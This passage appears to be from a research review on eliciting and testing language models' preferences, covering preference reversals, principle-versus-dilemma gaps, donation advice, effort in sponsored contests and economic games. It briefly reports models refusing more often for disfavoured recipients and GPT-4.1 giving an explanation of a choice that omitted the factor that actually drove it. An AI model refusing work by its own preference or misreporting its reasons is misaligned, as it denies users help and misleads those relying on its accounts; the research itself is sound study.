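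The usual explanation for people is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price in dollars draws attention to the prize, which is also in dollars. The same could be true of models, or they may have learned the pattern from human writing, possibly from articles about this effect. A model might also treat the question about selling as the start of a negotiation and ask for more than its true minimum. Its price would then be higher than the sure sum it values as much as the gamble, and the derivation above wouldn't apply.

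If a business asks a model which sales lead to call first and, in another conversation, how much each lead is worth, it may get opposite rankings and not notice.

### General principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared what models endorse in general with what they choose in particular situations. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and paraphrased each one ten times. They also posed specific dilemmas that tested the same principles. The share of answers that followed a principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points in GPT-4.1 and 36 in Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed neutral on 84% of the general questions, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

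A model with stable utilities can still show such a gap. GPT-4.1 agreed that one may sacrifice one life to save five, and it steered a driverless car away from five pedestrians and into one person. When swerving would hit two people instead of one, it stayed on course, which Gu and colleagues count as a departure from the principle. But a model that treats causing a death as *k* times as bad as allowing one will swerve into one person if *k* is below 5, and refuse to swerve into two if *k* is above 2.5. All three answers therefore follow from a fixed *k* of 3.

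In another example, GPT-4.1 answered yes to the general question of whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. It then chose the more attractive partner when playing a man called Peter, and the richer one when playing a woman called Kate. The first answer expresses a belief about people, and the role-played choices may draw on a belief about how men and women differ, so neither has to reflect the model's own preferences. But GPT-4.1 explained Kate's choice by compatibility and never mentioned gender, the only thing that had changed, which shows that a model's explanation of its choice can be unreliable. In the clinical experiments, Yamin and colleagues likewise found that models' stated costs were a poor guide to their decisions.

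### Advice, refusals and effort

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured preferences in one set of conversations and looked for their effects in others. They asked five unnamed frontier models to compare 72 possible donation recipients two at a time, and also to rank 36 of them in full. The two methods agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

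The preferences then predicted which recipient a model would advise a user to support, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to answer from their own preferences. The refusals are better evidence of an effect on behaviour. When the researchers removed the wording that pushed models to answer, all five refused more often for recipients they preferred less (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83).

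The models' preferences did not, however, consistently predict the quality of their work. Slama and colleagues told the models that a user was in a competition and that correct answers about short texts would earn money for a given recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no relation between preference and accuracy. In longer tasks that the models carried out as agents, preferences made no detectable difference.

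Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman test effort more thoroughly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes such as lives saved in different countries. They then told each model that it was entering a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The tasks were to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. In one version of each task, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two entries without seeing the outcomes.

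| What differed between the two entries | Share of contests won by the entry named first |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The utilities had predicted held-out choices well, but they made no reliable difference to the quality of the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The plea for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28, so the models could do better and the judges could detect the improvement. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in forced choices shouldn't count as evidence that those outcomes motivate a model.

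The result is a fair warning about motivation, but it doesn't prove the utilities wrong. A model has reason to work harder for a promised outcome only if it thinks the promise may be real and that extra effort will help it win. Suppose it gives the sponsor a 20% chance of existing, and extra effort would raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. If the two outcomes differ in utility by 2, the expected gain from extra effort is only 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04. The models' poorer work for harmful causes suggests that they don't ignore such promises completely, although a trained aversion to harmful text could produce the same effect without any belief in the sponsor. A well-trained assistant may also do its best whoever benefits, as its developer would want.

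### Three games and fifteen standard tasks

Axel Abels, Elias Fernández Domingos and Tom Lenaerts, in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, examine whether preferences from standard economic tasks predict how models play games where several goals conflict. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

In each game, the model and a scripted partner receive ten tokens a round for one to five rounds, and each decides how many to commit. In the public goods game, contributing lowers a player's own earnings but raises the players' total earnings. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they keep if their joint contributions fall short of a threshold. In the common-pool game, the players draw on a shared resource that can collapse. The choices also affect an environmental outcome that never adds to anyone's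 earnings. The researchers used 500 scenarios per game and repeated 100 of them ten times.

They describe what a model wants by the utility function below, up to a fixed scale:

U = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − g × payoff gap + v × environmental outcome

Here *m*, *v* and the size of *g* add up to 1. The altruism share *a* runs from 0, for an agent that counts only its own money, to 1, for one that counts only its partner's. A negative *g* means the agent likes inequality.

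A second set of numbers describes how the model chooses moves given its values: how closely it follows those values, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it picks at random. Abels and colleagues estimate both sets together. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't settle how to divide goals from planning. Abels and colleagues narrow the possibilities by listing the possible mistakes in advance and favouring near-optimal play, but they acknowledge that the resulting split is not unique.

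The comparison used 15 choice tasks, ten established and five new. In most of them, the model divides money or trades it against an environmental benefit. With no instructions about what to value, all three models weighed their partner's money about as heavily as their own in these tasks. In every game, however, their altruism share was close to zero. They also gave the environment a high weight in the tasks and a much lower one in the games.

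Different utilities can lead to the same move, so Abels and colleagues checked whether the gap affected behaviour. They used the utilities inferred from the tasks to predict the last round of each game, when the model has no later rounds to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the model earned more for itself than the utilities predicted.

Next they gave the models 24 personas, each described in words, such as one that cares only about the environment. One persona cared about nothing and had no target weights, which left 23 for comparison.

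| Weight the persona should have | Average estimate from the games | Average estimate from the standard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism share: 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism share: 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Money: 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Money: 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Environment: 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Environment: 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

Both sources recover the broad priorities. Across all the weights, the estimates correlated with the targets at 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the standard tasks. Finer differences were lost in the games, where personas meant to give money a weight of 1/3 or 1/2 came out at 0.47 and 0.48. The purely environmental persona averaged 0.76, but its estimates ranged from 0.99 in the collective-risk game to 0.42 in the common-pool game.

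Models fitted in one game also helped predict choices in the others. Abels and colleagues transferred both sets of numbers to a new game without refitting and compared the predictions with those of a perfect planner that had the persona's intended weights. The transferred models usually predicted the language model's actual move at least as often as the planner did. They did slightly worse for Qwen when the new game was the common-pool game, and for Muse when transferred from the common-pool game to the public goods game. Models fitted in the collective-risk game transferred best in every case, perhaps because that game shares features with both of the others.

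Every game used the same persona instructions, so some of the agreement between games reflects a model following those instructions consistently rather than its own values. The runs without a persona are better evidence of those values. In them, altruism stayed near zero across games, but the weight on the environment was higher in the collective-risk game than in the common-pool game.

### What the games assume about beliefs

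The prompt specifies the rule the model's partner follows, such as copying the model's last move. Abels and colleagues assume the model believes its partner follows that rule, so their method is an assumed-probability method.

What a contribution reveals about altruism depends on how the model expects its partner to respond. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the other player, and two rounds remain. By contributing a token, the model loses 0.6 and its partner gains 0.8. If the partner copies that move in the last round, the partner loses 0.6 and the model gains 0.8, so both end up 0.2 ahead. A model that expects this would contribute whatever its altruism share *a* (the weight it puts on its partner's payoff, from 0 to 1), so the contribution reveals nothing about altruism. If the model expects its partner to contribute nothing regardless, it will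 contribute only if 0.8 × *a* exceeds 0.6 × (1 − *a*), which requires an altruism share above 0.43. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the model expected copying would miss that altruism.

Mistaken beliefs about the partner are unlikely to explain the gap between the games and the standard tasks in one case, the last round of the public goods game. In that round, the cost of a contribution and its benefit to the partner don't depend on what the partner does. Beliefs about the partner could matter only through the difference between the two players' payoffs, which the models hardly seemed to care about. Yet Muse and Qwen kept far more for themselves than the standard tasks predicted. Something else probably made them less generous, perhaps the competitive feel of a game.

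### Comparing the two methods on one model

No known study directly compares choice-only and assumed-probability utilities on the same model. Abels and colleagues come closest. They inferred utilities from standard tasks, most of which need no assumption about what a partner will do, and from games, which do need one. The two sets of utilities differed, but so did the tasks, so the difference can't be attributed to the method.

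A cleaner comparison would estimate the same cost ratio twice, once from the model's choices between lists of a hospital's past errors and once from its diagnoses and reported probabilities. If the lists gave a ratio of 4 and the diagnoses gave 2, the reported probabilities might be wrong, or the model might weigh errors differently when it reads about them than when it risks making them. Repeating the diagnoses with a second wording would show how much wording alone changes the ratio. If rewording moved it from 2 to 4, the disagreement between the methods would not be evidence against the reported probabilities.
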